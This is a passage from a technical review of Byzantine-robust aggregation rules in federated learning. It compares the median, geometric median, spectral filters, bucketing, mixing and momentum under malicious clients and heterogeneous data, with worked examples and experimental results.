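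| Measure of honest disagreement | Size in the example | √d in the median's bound? |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared distance from the mean | 1,000,000σ² | No |
| Largest variance in any direction | σ² | Yes |
| Average distance from the mean | 1,000σ | Not necessarily |

Bolatov and colleagues use the last measure. Their bound for the coordinate-wise median has a factor of √d that their bound for the geometric median lacks. They describe this as "a known limitation of coordinate-wise aggregation rules" under such definitions, but here the factor comes from the proof.

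The proof first bounds the median's error in a single coordinate by 2(n − f)/(n − 2f) times the average honest distance. It then adds up the coordinates and converts sums of absolute values into Euclidean lengths, which introduces a factor of √d. The triangle inequality makes that conversion unnecessary. Let aᵢ be the vector of honest client i's absolute differences from the mean, so that its length is the client's distance from the mean. In every coordinate, the median's error is at most 2(n − f)/(n − 2f) times the average of the aᵢ. By the triangle inequality, the length of that average is at most the average length of the aᵢ. The coordinate-wise median therefore has the same constant as the geometric median, 2.67 in the example, with no √d.

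The choice of measure matters most when some directions are much noisier than others. The ratio of the typical honest distance to the largest standard deviation in any direction is √d only if the noise is equally strong in every direction. If the noise were confined to 100 directions and equally strong in each, the ratio would be 10, even for a model with a million parameters. Attackers could then shift the median by at most about 3.2 times that largest standard deviation. This limit therefore depends on how many directions carry substantial noise, which can be far fewer than d.

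Privacy protection can remove this advantage. Guerraoui and colleagues analyse privacy noise that is equally strong in every coordinate, so all d directions become noisy. The squared gradient threshold in their relaxed resilience condition must then grow in proportion to d, although larger batches and a larger dataset lower it.

### Convex hulls, boxes and balls

Other researchers make no assumptions about noise and study only where the output can lie relative to the honest updates. They call limits on its location validity conditions. The strictest common one, convex validity, requires the output to lie in the convex hull of the honest updates, which is the set of all their weighted averages. Box validity requires only that each coordinate of the output lie between the lowest and highest honest values for that coordinate.

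The coordinate-wise median satisfies box validity but not convex validity. In the earlier example with honest updates (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the median (0, 0, 0) lies outside their convex hull but is a corner of the smallest box containing them.

Convex validity is impractical for large models because it requires n > (d + 1)f. A model with a million parameters would need more than a million clients to tolerate a single malicious one. *Practical Validity Conditions for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* (Cambus, Milentijević and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a condition based on the smallest ball that contains all the honest updates. The distance from the output to the ball's centre must be at most c times the ball's radius. Requiring c = 1 would again take too many clients, but a constant somewhat above 1 is achievable whenever most clients are honest.

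Their best rule achieves c below √2, but it has to consider every group of n − f clients. With 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, there are about 5 × 10²⁰ such groups. They prove the following constants for more practical rules, shown here for the same numbers of clients.

| Rule | Formula for c | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum-diameter averaging | 1 + 2f/(n − f) | 1.5 |
| Geometric median | 2(n − f)/(n − 2f) | 2.67 |
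| Medoid | (3n − 2f)/(n − 2f) | 4.33 |

Minimum-diameter averaging finds the set of n − f updates with the smallest maximum pairwise distance and averages them. The medoid is the update with the smallest total distance to the others.

For box validity, Cambus and colleagues obtain only c = √d. In each coordinate, every honest value lies within one radius of the ball's centre, so any point in the box does too. Over d coordinates, the point's distance from the centre is therefore at most √d radii, which is 1,000 radii for a million parameters.

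This bound covers every point in the box, but the median can't reach the worst ones. With 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, the rank bounds limit its squared error to 49/31 of the honest variance. The honest variance plus the squared distance from the honest mean to the ball's centre is at most the squared radius. The median is therefore always within √(1 + 49/31), or about 1.61, radii of the centre. This guarantee is better than the one Cambus and colleagues prove for the geometric median.

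The ball's radius depends on d, although none of these constants do. In the example the radius is about 1,000σ, so the error can be hundreds of σ even when c = 1.5.

Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues (2025), in *Centroid Approximation for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning*, compare a rule's error with the uncertainty any server faces. They compute the average of every group of n − f updates and take the smallest ball containing all these averages. At least one group contains only honest clients, but the server can't tell which. A rule's approximation ratio is the distance between its output and the honest average, divided by the radius of this ball.

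Suppose a fourth, malicious client joins the three in the example and sends (0, 0, 0). Each coordinate now has three zeros and a one. Any of the four clients could be the malicious one, so a rule that guarantees box validity must stay within the values left in each coordinate after removing the highest and the lowest. Only zeros remain, so every such rule must output (0, 0, 0), as the median does. This output is 0.577 away from the honest average of (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), or 2.12 times the ball's radius of 0.272.

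A similar construction with more clients proves that every box-valid rule has a worst-case ratio of at least √(½ min(⌊(n − f)/f⌋, d)). In a large model, this bound depends only on the fraction of clients that are malicious, and it is just 1.41 when that fraction is a fifth. The best upper bound is 2√min(n, d), or 20 with 100 clients, so the true worst-case ratio could be much higher than 1.41.

Convex validity is stricter but gives a worse result. Where it is possible, its best ratio is 2d, because the malicious clients can shrink the region of safe outputs to a single badly placed point. Minimum-diameter averaging has a ratio of 2. The centre of the ball has the best possible ratio, 1, but in the experiments it needed far more training rounds than minimum-diameter averaging, even without attackers. Being close to the average in one round therefore doesn't guarantee fast training.

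*Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning* (Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to the honest geometric median. A rule based on boxes has a ratio of at most 2√d, while Krum's ratio is unbounded. The unbounded ratio is weak evidence about Krum's safety, because the proof uses a case where the malicious clients send nothing. Only one group of n − f updates then exists, so the ball has a radius of zero, and any difference between Krum's output and the geometric median, however small, makes the ratio infinite.

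### The geometric median

Because the geometric median works with whole vectors, it might seem to avoid the accumulation of errors. It does so only slightly.

Each update pulls the geometric median towards itself with the same force, however far away it is. If the malicious clients all pull in one direction, their combined force is 0.2 per client in the system. The honest clients pull in all directions, so their forces cancel while the output is at their centre. Once it has moved a distance x, each honest client pulls back with an average force of about x/√(x² + dσ²). The forces balance when

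0.8 × x/√(x² + dσ²) = 0.2,

which gives x = 0.258√d σ, or 258σ. That is about a fifth less than the coordinate-wise median's shift, but it grows with √d in the same way. Honest updates are 1,000σ away, so the output has to move a long way before they offer much resistance.

The geometric median can also leave the convex hull of the honest updates, so its main advantages over the coordinate-wise median are that it shifts somewhat less here and doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates.

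### Spectral filters

A spectral filter looks for the direction in which the updates vary most. Zhu and colleagues build on filters that Diakonikolas and colleagues introduced in 2016. The basic procedure is:

1. Compute the average of the updates and the direction in which their variance is largest.
2. If that variance is below a threshold, output the average and stop.
3. Otherwise, score each update by its squared distance from the average along that direction.
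4. Remove the updates with the highest scores or reduce their weights, and start again.

In the earlier attack, 20 clients were all 1,000σ from the mean in the same direction. That total distance was ordinary, but an honest update typically deviates by only σ along any one direction chosen in advance. The 20 clients raised the variance in their shared direction to about 160,000σ², so with enough clients the filter would detect them easily.

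To avoid detection, the malicious clients have to keep the variance below the threshold in every direction. This limits how far they can all shift their updates in the same direction, regardless of d. With unlimited clients, Zhu and colleagues' threshold is 2(1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε)² times σ², or 4.4σ² when a fifth of clients are malicious (ε = 0.2). Those clients could then shift the average by about 0.95σ without triggering the filter, compared with 319σ for the median.

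This result needs an enormous number of clients. With too few, even honest updates vary a lot in some direction by chance, so the threshold has to be higher. Zhu and colleagues multiply it by

1 + d log(d/p)/(nε),

where p is the accepted probability of failure. With a million parameters and p = 0.05, the second term falls to 1 only at about 84 million clients. With 100 clients, the threshold rises to about 3.7 million σ², and the attack with a variance of 160,000σ² passes.

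That threshold allows for much worse noise than the example contains. If the noise were normal and equally strong in all directions, the largest variance of 100 honest updates in any direction would be only about 10,000σ². A threshold just above that would catch the attack and limit a shared shift to about 50σ, which is less than the sampling error of the honest updates. But the server would have to know σ and be confident that honest updates have this kind of noise.

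Zhu and colleagues also consider dividing clients randomly into buckets and filtering the bucket averages. This removes a log d factor from the error rate. But one malicious client can corrupt its bucket's average, and if a fifth of clients are malicious, about 36 per cent of buckets of two contain at least one. They do not determine what fraction of malicious clients the bucketed filter can tolerate.

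Filtering also takes more computation than the median. In their comparison, the computation grows with εn²d³ for filtering and with nd for the median, ignoring logarithms. For the example, these expressions are 2 × 10²¹ and 10⁸. They note that other solvers can reduce the filter's computation to roughly the median's, but practical shortcuts may weaken the guarantee. Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023), in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions*, found an attack that defeats the dimension-free bound in practical implementations of these stronger defences.

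### Random projection

Random projection reduces the number of coordinates the server has to compare. In *Dimensionality Reduction for Robust Federated Learning*, Zuo, Li and colleagues (2026) multiply each update by a random matrix that shortens it from d numbers to k. The server runs a distance-based rule on the short vectors to get a weight for each client, then applies those weights to the original updates.

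The method works because a suitable random matrix approximately preserves the distances between all the updates. For a relative error of at most t in the squared distances, with a failure probability of p, it is enough to have

k ≥ (18/t²)(n + 2 ln(2/p)).

The required projection size k depends on the number of clients but not on the number of parameters d. With 100 clients, t = 0.5 and p = 0.05, about 7,700 numbers per client are enough. A more accurate projection with t = 0.1 increases k to about 193,000, which is still about a fifth of the million original coordinates.

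Lower precision (a larger t) weakens the guarantee. Zuo and colleagues prove that projection multiplies the bound on the squared error from malicious clients by (1 + t)/(1 − t), which is 1.22 for t = 0.1 and 3 for t = 0.5.

The method works for rules that give each client a single weight, such as Krum and the geometric median, but not for the coordinate-wise median or the trimmed mean, because each projected number mixes many coordinates. Zuo and colleagues also list Bulyan as suitable, but its second stage compares values coordinate by coordinate, so it still needs the full updates.

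Projection makes these rules faster without making them more robust. It preserves distances, so a malicious update at an ordinary distance from the honest ones still looks ordinary after projection. Zuo and colleagues' error bound is also proportional to the total variance of an honest update, which is a million σ² in the example, so the bound still grows with d.

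## What the rules do when honest clients have different data

The calculations so far mostly assume that honest clients draw their data from one distribution, so their updates differ only by chance. Real clients often have different data, because hospitals treat different patients and phone users type different words. A robust rule can then discard useful data even when nobody is attacking.

### Ten honest clients

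Suppose a model has one parameter, w, and each of ten honest clients has a loss of ½(w − a)². Six clients have a = 0 and four have a = 5. A client's gradient is w − a, so combining the gradients amounts to combining the ten values of a. Training settles at the value the rule gives for those ten values.

Averaging settles at 2, where the average loss is lowest. The median settles at 0, because the fifth and sixth sorted values are both 0. A trimmed mean that removes two values from each end averages four 0s and two 5s, which gives 1.67.

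Krum with f = 2 compares each client with its six nearest neighbours. A client at 0 has five neighbours at 0 and one at 5, so its score is 25. A client at 5 has three neighbours at 5 and three at 0, so its score is 75. Krum therefore settles at 0. Multi-Krum with m = 8 keeps all six clients at 0 and two of those at 5, so it settles at 1.25.

A MAD filter also gives 0, because the MAD is zero and the filter discards the four clients at 5. FedTether's scale also falls to zero, so its penalty-free zone doesn't protect them. The result doesn't depend on exact ties. If the six clients had values of ±0.1, ±0.3 and ±0.5, and the four had 4.6, 4.9, 5.1 and 5.4, the MAD would be 0.8, and a cutoff of three scaled MADs would still exclude everything above 3.96.

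| Rule | Settles at | Average loss | Loss of each of the six | Loss of each of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 4.50 |
| Trimmed mean, two off each end | 1.67 | 3.06 | 1.39 | 5.56 |
| Multi-Krum, f = 2, m = 8 | 1.25 | 3.28 | 0.78 | 7.03 |
| Median, Krum or MAD filter | 0 | 5.00 | 0 | 12.50 |

Compared with averaging, the median lowers the loss for the six clients in the majority but raises it so much for the minority that the average loss goes from 3 to 5.

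In this example, the gap between the median and the mean stays at 2 however much data the clients collect, because their true gradients differ. If all clients drew their data from the same skewed distribution, the gap would shrink as each client collected more.

The same thing happens with real images. In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) trained a digit classifier on 20 honest clients, using data in which some digits were much rarer than others. When they split the data by digit, the median reached 80.4 per cent accuracy, while averaging reached 98.8 per cent. The median had in effect learned only the two or three most common digits.

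### Why the server can't tell rare data from an attack

Suppose the server receives the same ten values but knows that up to four clients may be malicious. The right answer is the mean of the honest clients' values, which is 2 if all ten are honest, 0 if the four clients at 5 are malicious, and 3.33 if four of the six clients at 0 are malicious. The server receives identical updates in all three cases, so its output is at least 1.67 away from the right answer in at least one of them.

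Malicious clients can exploit this by copying an honest client, which gives that client's data extra weight. Karimireddy and colleagues tested this attack with images of digits divided among clients by label. When a fifth of the clients were malicious, accuracy was 64 per cent with the median and 93 per cent with plain averaging.

Some attacks may still leave traces that the distance between updates doesn't capture. In *Towards Attack-tolerant Federated Learning via Critical Parameter Analysis*, Han, Park and colleagues (2023) found that honest clients tend to agree on which parameters matter most and least, even when their data differ. The poisoned models they tested disturbed that pattern. Their defence compares each client's lists of most and least important parameters instead of whole updates. It can't detect a malicious client that copies an honest one, because their lists are the same.

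### A lower bound on the error

Karimireddy and colleagues turned the argument about indistinguishable clients into a theorem. Let G² be an upper bound on the average squared distance between the honest clients' true gradients and their mean. For any training algorithm, there are losses for which the squared length of the honest gradient at the final model is at least of order εG². More rounds or larger batches cannot reduce this error. In the ten-client example, the average squared distance is 6 at every value of w.

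Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, objected that a fixed limit G² doesn't exist even for some simple problems. In their example, two clients fit a one-parameter linear regression, and their gradients are w and 0. The average squared distance is w²/4, which grows without limit as w does. They therefore allow the disagreement to grow with the overall gradient:

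average squared distance ≤ G² + B² × (squared length of the mean honest gradient).

Under this condition, no algorithm can guarantee a bounded error unless f/n is below 1/(2 + B²). The usual limit of one half applies only when B is zero.

The proof uses three groups of clients. The first group of f clients has sharply curved losses minimized at a distant point z. The second group, also of f clients, has equally curved losses minimized at 0. The remaining n − 2f clients have nearly flat losses, also minimized at 0. If the second group is malicious, the honest optimum is close to z, because the nearly flat losses barely affect it. If the first group is malicious, the honest optimum is 0. The server receives the same updates in both cases. Once f/n reaches 1/(2 + B²), z can be arbitrarily far away without violating the condition.

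The paper also proves an upper bound for gradient descent with any rule that has a finite κ, the robustness coefficient from the worst-case analysis. If κB² is below 1, the average squared gradient falls to at most κG²/(1 − κB²). The next table applies both results to 20 clients, four of them malicious. The errors are squared gradients in multiples of G². The rank bounds give a κ of 1/3 for the trimmed mean and 9/7 for the median.

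| B² | Malicious fraction must be below | Error no algorithm can beat | Guarantee, trimmed mean | Guarantee, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 1.29 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0.13 | 0.50 | None |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.25 | 1.00 | None |
| 3 | 1/5 | Unlimited | None | None |

Allouah and colleagues knew of no rule that achieves the smallest possible κ, but the trimmed mean does, by the rank argument. It can therefore tolerate any malicious fraction below the theoretical limit if the server knows f. The median loses its guarantee much earlier, when B² reaches 7/9.

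Their experiment with digits suggests that the lower limit matters in practice. Each of ten honest clients had images of only one digit, and the malicious clients reversed the signs of their gradients. Training failed with the median, the trimmed mean, Krum and the geometric median once more than about a quarter of clients were malicious, even though the server first mixed the updates in a way designed for heterogeneous data.

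The lower bound disappears if G is zero, which means that one model minimises every honest client's loss. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training can then reach the exact optimum if B and ε are small enough. They argue that large neural networks usually come close to this condition because they have enough parameters to fit everyone's data. A single number can't give all ten clients zero loss, but a larger model might if the clients' inputs revealed which group they belonged to.

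### Why median-based training stalls

Chen, Chen and colleagues analysed median-based training without attackers in *Distributed Training with Heterogeneous Data* (2019). This training stops where the median gradient is zero, even if the mean gradient is not zero. In their example, three clients have the same kind of loss as above, with a = 1, 2 and 10. Training stops at 2, where the mean gradient is −2.33, but the average loss is lowest at 4.33.

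When honest clients have different data, the final gradient under median aggregation is provably limited by the gap between the expected median and the mean, and there are cases in which the gradient never becomes small. The same problem affects signSGD, in which clients save communication by sending only the sign of each gradient entry, because the server takes a majority vote, and with an odd number of clients the winning sign is the sign of the median.

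Clients can bring the expected median closer to the mean by adding symmetric random noise to their gradients. Without noise, the median depends only on how many values lie on each side of it. With noise, a value close to the middle is more likely to cross it than a distant one, so the median also depends on how far away the values are. If the noise has standard deviation b, the gap between the expected median and the mean is at most of order R²/b, where R is the largest difference between two clients' values.

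For a large population with the same six-to-four split as the ten clients, normal noise with b = 1 moves the median from 0 to 0.97. The median moves to 1.81 with b = 2.5 and to 1.96 with b = 5, close to the mean of 2.

The training theorem bounds the squared gradient after T rounds by a quantity of order d^(3/4)/T^(1/4), and it requires noise that grows in proportion to T^(1/4). Ignoring constants, a model with a million parameters (d = 10⁶) would need 10¹⁸ rounds to bring the bound below 1. Chen and colleagues expect a fixed amount of noise to be enough in practice, and point out that training on small random batches already adds some.

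In their experiments, each machine had examples of only one or two digits. SignSGD stalled without noise, but either adding noise or using random batches reduced the gradient. The noise was too weak to close the gap between the median and the mean, so they acknowledge that it may have helped partly by making training explore more.

Noise makes the median easier to attack when honest clients agree, but harder to attack when they are split six to four. If every honest value is 0, then without noise a malicious minority can't move the median, but with b = 5 a malicious fifth of clients could move it by about 1.6. If six in ten honest values are 0 and the rest are 5, then without noise a malicious fifth can move the median from 0 to 5, because the clients at 0 are no longer a majority. With b = 5, they can move it only from 1.96 to 3.76.

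### Client momentum

Client momentum replaces each gradient with a running average. In every round, client i computes its gradient gᵢ on a random batch, updates

mᵢ ← βmᵢ + (1 − β)gᵢ,

and sends mᵢ. The server then applies the median or another rule to the n running averages. With β = 0.9, a running average mostly reflects the last ten or so gradients.

The method addresses noise from random batches. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) proves that any rule that ignores earlier rounds can be left with a permanent error, even if all clients have the same data distribution. Malicious clients can hide a small bias within the noise and repeat it every round. The lower bound on the excess loss is proportional to ε times the variance of the noise.

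Averaging over time reduces the honest clients' noise but not an attacker's constant offset. With β = 0.9, the standard deviation of an honest client's noise falls from σ to about 0.23σ, so a malicious value 0.3σ from the centre is 1.3 standard deviations out instead of 0.3. With β = 0.99, it is 4.2 standard deviations out, beyond a typical MAD cutoff.

Karimireddy and colleagues prove that, with momentum, the error goes to zero as training continues, at a rate of order √((1/n + ε)/T), if the aggregation rule's squared error is at most proportional to ε times the squared distance between honest updates. Their rule, centred clipping, starts from a reference point, usually the previous round's output. It pulls any update that lies more than a set distance from that point back to that distance, then averages the updates. Their proof for this rule covers only malicious fractions up to a tenth.

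Farhadkhani and colleagues extended the guarantee to the median, the trimmed mean and a variant of Krum for any f below n/2. Their proof depends mainly on the honest clients' running averages moving closer together during training, which makes malicious updates harder to disguise. A running average also lags behind the current gradient, so the proof requires a small learning rate.

Both results assume that all clients' data come from one distribution. If the distributions differ, the clients' running averages approach different gradients, and the median still discards the minority. *Fixing by Mixing* proves a bound for this case with a permanent term of 36κG². Momentum removes the error caused by batch noise but not the error caused by differences between clients' data.

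Momentum can even increase the median's bias. Suppose the clients in the six-to-four population have normal batch noise with a standard deviation of 5. Without momentum, this noise brings the median to 1.96. Momentum with β = 0.9 reduces the noise's standard deviation to 1.15, and the median falls back to 1.11. Reducing the noise protects against attackers who exploit it, but also moves the median away from the mean.

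Momentum doesn't lower the number of malicious clients the median can tolerate, and each client only has to store one extra vector. However, the same clients have to take part in many rounds, because a phone that takes part once has only one gradient to average. The guarantee also requires the set of malicious clients to stay fixed. Karimireddy and colleagues note that if this set can change every round, the lower bound for rules without memory applies to every algorithm.

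### Bucketing

In Karimireddy and colleagues' bucketing method, the server randomly shuffles the n updates, divides them into buckets of s, averages each bucket, and applies the robust rule, here the median, to the n/s averages. It forms new buckets each round.

With buckets of two, the ten clients form five pairs, and each pair's average is 0, 2.5 or 5. The median of the five averages is 2.5 unless the four clients at 5 all pair up with one another, which makes it 0. That happens in one of 21 shuffles on average, so training settles around 2.38, with an average loss of 3.07 instead of the 5 that the median gives without buckets. Bucketing also improves a MAD filter with a cutoff of three, which keeps all five averages whenever exactly one pair consists of two clients at 5. Training with this filter settles around 2.10.

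Bucketing with s clients per bucket divides the variance between honest inputs by s. But a malicious client corrupts its bucket's average, so the fraction of malicious inputs can be up to s times as high. With ten clients, for example, the median tolerates four malicious ones without bucketing but only two when clients are averaged in pairs.

Karimireddy and colleagues prove that if the server chooses the bucket size s to suit the malicious fraction ε, the expected squared error is of order ε times the squared distance between honest updates. This holds for the geometric median when fewer than half of the clients are malicious, and for Krum when fewer than a quarter are. The bound for the coordinate-wise median has an extra factor of d, which they suspect comes from measuring distances between whole vectors. When ε is small, this bound is better than the median's guarantee without bucketing,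 which does not improve as ε falls. In their digit test without attackers, buckets of two raised the median's accuracy from 80.4 to 95.6 per cent.

Averaging the buckets takes only about as long as reading the updates, but the method depends on chance. Allouah and colleagues object that an unlucky shuffle can leave the honest inputs as different as before, as when the four clients at 5 are paired with each other, so the worst case in a single round doesn't improve.

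### Nearest-neighbour mixing

*Fixing by Mixing* groups updates by distance instead of at random. For each update, the server finds the n − f nearest updates, counting the update itself, and replaces it with their average. It then applies the median to the n averages. Any two sets of n − f clients have at least n − 2f members in common, so the averages tend to be much more alike than the original updates.

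With ten clients and f = 2, each average includes eight clients. A client at 0 moves to 1.25, the average of six 0s and two 5s. A client at 5 moves to 2.5, the average of four 5s and four 0s. The median therefore rises from 0 to 1.25. With f = 4, however, each average includes only six clients. The average for a client at 0 then consists of six 0s, so the client stays at 0 and mixing doesn't help the median.

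The following table compares the repairs on the ten clients, who compute exact gradients with no batch noise.

| What the median receives | Settles at | Average loss | Malicious clients tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten updates | 0 | 5.00 | 4 |
| Ten running averages | 0 | 5.00 | 4 |
| Five bucket averages | 2.38 | 3.07 | 2 |
| Ten neighbour averages, f = 2 | 1.25 | 3.28 | 2 |
| Ten neighbour averages, f = 4 | 0 | 5.00 | 4 |

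In this example, the server recovers minority data only by giving up some protection against attackers. Mixing and bucketing let more of the four clients' values into the result, and malicious values could enter the same way.

Allouah and colleagues prove that mixing changes a rule's robustness coefficient from κ to at most

8f/(n − f) × (κ + 1).

Unlike bucketing's guarantee, this one involves no randomness, and it covers any f below n/2. For a small malicious fraction, it gives the median and Krum an error of the best possible order, εG², but the constant is large. Using the rank bounds, with 100 clients, five of them malicious, the formula lowers the median's κ from 1.07 to 0.87. With 20 malicious clients it gives 5.2, worse than the median's 1.58 alone. Once a ninth of the clients are malicious, the formula cannot show an improvement.

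Mixing did better in experiments than the formula suggests. When four of 17 clients were malicious and the honest clients had very different data, the lowest digit-recognition accuracy across five attacks was 19 per cent with the median alone, 43 per cent with the median and bucketing, and 75 per cent with the median and mixing. Mixing also helped the trimmed mean, even though its worst-case error already has the best possible order without mixing. Allouah and colleagues think an average-case analysis might explain this.

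Mixing requires the server to compare every pair of updates, so the computation grows with dn² instead of the median's dn. Krum requires about the same amount of computation, and both methods need an estimate of f.

### Newer rules for heterogeneous data

Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, show that centred clipping remains biased when clients have different data, because a distant outlier still shifts the average by the maximum amount that clipping allows. Their rule starts from an initial estimate and repeatedly moves it towards the updates within a distance τ of it, ignoring the rest.

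This is similar to a MAD filter on whole clients. The theorem sets the cutoff τ using the honest clients' mean and variance, which the server doesn't know, so in practice the server estimates them with the coordinate-wise median and the sum of the squared MADs. In tests on digits, the estimated cutoff worked about as well as the true one.

The estimates can still exclude a minority of clients. For the ten clients with f = 2, the estimated centre and spread are both 0, and the result depends on where the rule starts. If it starts at 2, the cutoff is 4, which includes everyone, and the output stays at 2. If it starts at 1, the cutoff is 2, which excludes the four clients at 5, and the output falls to 0.

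Wang and colleagues also tested the earlier fixes with 20 clients. Bucketing failed when more than four clients were malicious. Mixing helped when clients' data differed moderately, but not when they differed extremely.

In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025), Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues argue that removing suspicious clients and weighting the rest equally can leave some labels underrepresented. Their server learns the weights during training. It first sends clients a trial model, and they return their losses and gradients. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the weighted loss, while capping each client's weight and the number of clients included. This takes two exchanges per round, but Parsa and colleagues report that faster training can make up for the extra communication.

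The objective may favour the majority, because the server can reduce the weighted loss by giving less weight to clients that the model fits badly. If the cap in the ten-client example is a sixth of the total weight per client, the server can reach a loss of zero by giving no weight to the four clients at 5. A lower cap prevents this but lets the server exclude fewer attackers.

*ProDiGy* (2025) bases its rule on both the proximity and the dissimilarity of updates, because differences between honest clients let attackers hide. In its experiments, the method kept models useful in some settings where established rules failed. *FedTilt* (2025) adds adjustable "tilt" values to the training objective and aims for both fairness between clients and resistance to persistent outliers.

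Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning*, question the goal of training a single model for all clients. In their method, clients jointly train the part of a network that extracts features from the data, and each client keeps its own final layer. The server applies a robust rule only to the shared part. Their error bound has no permanent term for differences between the clients' models, and the remaining terms shrink with more data or more rounds. If each of the ten clients could keep its own value of w, all ten would have a loss of zero. The method helps less if clients also need different features, or if a client has too little data to train its own layer.

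### Whether to accept the loss of minority data

The case for accepting the loss is that it has a limit, whereas an attacker can damage a plain average without limit. In the ten-client example, the median adds 2 to the average loss. Some unusual data are also wrong, and a server that gives full weight to every outlying hospital will give the same weight to one with a miscalibrated scanner. Excluded clients may be able to adapt the shared model to their own data afterwards.

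Excluding honest clients with unusual data does harm even if there is no attack, and it can affect the same clients in every round. Their data may be the main reason for training together, for instance if only a few hospitals treat a rare disease. Excluding them also makes the reported accuracy misleading if the test data come mostly from the other clients. It doesn't guarantee safety either, because differences between honest clients reduce the number of attackers that any rule can tolerate.

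The choice depends on how likely an attack is and how much damage it could do. Suppose other checks limit the damage from an attack on the plain average to an increase of 20 in the average loss, and the median would prevent all of it. The median's extra loss of 2 is then worthwhile only if the chance of an attack is above 10 per cent.

An operator also has to measure the two losses in accuracy separately. If a large hospital turns malicious, accuracy falls partly because of what it sends and partly because its honest data are gone. Malkani separates these effects, since no aggregation rule can recover data the hospital no longer contributes. For an honest minority, the data are still there, and an operator can measure the loss the rule causes by comparing each client's accuracy with and without the rule in a trial where every client is known to be honest.

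## Simulated attacks: what the controlled comparisons found

The proofs bound the damage that the worst possible attackers could do, while experiments measure the damage that particular attackers did to particular models. A good score against one attack doesn't guarantee that a rule will withstand another, but a single attack that ruins the model shows that the rule can fail.

### The usual design

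In most experiments, researchers divide a public set of labelled images among 10 to 100 simulated clients, make a fixed share of the clients malicious, and train the same model with each aggregation rule. They then compare how accurately the resulting models classify new images. The most common datasets are MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). Each has ten classes, so random guessing scores about 10 per cent.

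The parameter of a Dirichlet distribution usually controls how much the clients' data differ. At 10, every client gets nearly the same mix of classes, while at 0.1 some clients have images from only a few classes.

In the simplest attacks, malicious clients train on wrong labels, reverse the direction of their updates or send random noise. Stealthy attackers stay within the normal spread of honest updates, and adaptive attackers also take the server's defence into account. For backdoors, researchers report the success rate, the share of images containing the attacker's trigger that the model misclassifies as the attacker intended.

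### The first experiments

Yin and colleagues divided MNIST's 60,000 training images at random among ten clients, one of which trained on systematically wrong labels. This attack produces updates of moderate size. With averaging, a small neural network reached 94.3 per cent accuracy without the attack and 77.3 per cent with it. Under attack, the median raised accuracy to 87.4 per cent, recovering 59 per cent of the loss, and the trimmed mean raised it to 90.7 per cent, recovering 79 per cent.

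Yin and colleagues also trained a simpler model, logistic regression, with two malicious clients among 40. Accuracy with averaging fell from 88.0 to 76.8 per cent, while the median reached 87.2 per cent and the trimmed mean 86.9 per cent. This time the median did better than the trimmed mean, but only by 0.3 points. They didn't report how either rule performs without attackers, so it is unclear how much of the remaining loss came from the attack and how much from the rule itself.

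Their one-round algorithm, in which clients send only their final parameters, also worked in a test that did not meet the conditions of its proof. When one of ten clients trained on random labels, the median reached 89.0 per cent accuracy and averaging reached 83.7 per cent. Averaging without an attack reached 91.8 per cent.

Xie and colleagues used 20 clients and repeated each experiment ten times. Without an attack, Multi-Krum, the geometric median and the mean of the n − f values nearest the median all learned as fast as averaging. The coordinate-wise median was slightly slower, and Krum was among the slowest. When six clients sent random noise, averaging failed but all the robust rules still worked.

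The median did much worse against six attackers who knew every honest gradient and sent enormous values in the direction opposite to the sum of those gradients. Both the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median converged to bad solutions. (Elsewhere in the paper, Xie and colleagues describe the median's problem more mildly, as slower convergence.) The rank bounds show how this can happen. With six malicious values on the same side, the median of all 20 is the average of the fourth and fifth honest values from that side, out of 14. For normal data, this is about 0.56σ from the honest mean. In any coordinate where the honest mean is smaller than that in magnitude, the median typically has the wrong sign.

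The mean of the values nearest the median performed as if there were no attack. The server was set to drop six values, the true number of bad ones, and those were so extreme that the 14 it kept were exactly the honest ones. A MAD filter should also do well in this case, but Xie and colleagues didn't test one.

Another attack spread the corruption across clients by changing one of the 20 values in each of the first 1,000 coordinates. Only the coordinate-wise median and the mean around it still worked, as the theory predicts. Krum and Multi-Krum failed whatever value of f the server used.

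Researchers later designed stealthier attacks that exploit the statistics each rule relies on. *FoggyTrust* (2026) reports that Krum, the trimmed mean and the median are all vulnerable to them.

### FedTether against five other rules

Al-Masri tested FedTether, which uses a MAD to reduce the weight of clients far from the coordinate-wise median. The main experiment used CIFAR-10 and ten clients, three of them malicious. The clients' data differed considerably (Dirichlet parameter 0.3). The table gives the mean and standard deviation of accuracy, in per cent, after 25 rounds across five runs.

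| Rule | Stealthy attack | Reversed updates | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging (FedAvg) | 68.1 ± 4.9 | 55.1 ± 10.7 | 9.4 ± 1.6 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 49.2 ± 3.4 | 46.9 ± 6.4 | 71.3 ± 2.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 59.0 ± 4.5 | 47.2 ± 1.5 | 9.6 ± 0.6 |
| Multi-Krum | 38.7 ± 9.4 | 55.2 ± 5.5 | 72.6 ± 2.1 |
| Geometric median (RFA) | 60.9 ± 6.2 | 60.2 ± 6.4 | 72.6 ± 2.4 |
| FedTether, fixed | 68.5 ± 5.2 | 60.0 ± 3.7 | 72.4 ± 1.9 |
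| FedTether, adaptive | 67.8 ± 4.8 | 60.0 ± 5.0 | 72.8 ± 1.8 |

FedTether is at or near the top in every column. Its clearest advantage over the geometric median is under the stealthy attack, where the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference is 4.9 to 10.4 points. The two rules perform about equally against reversed updates and noise.

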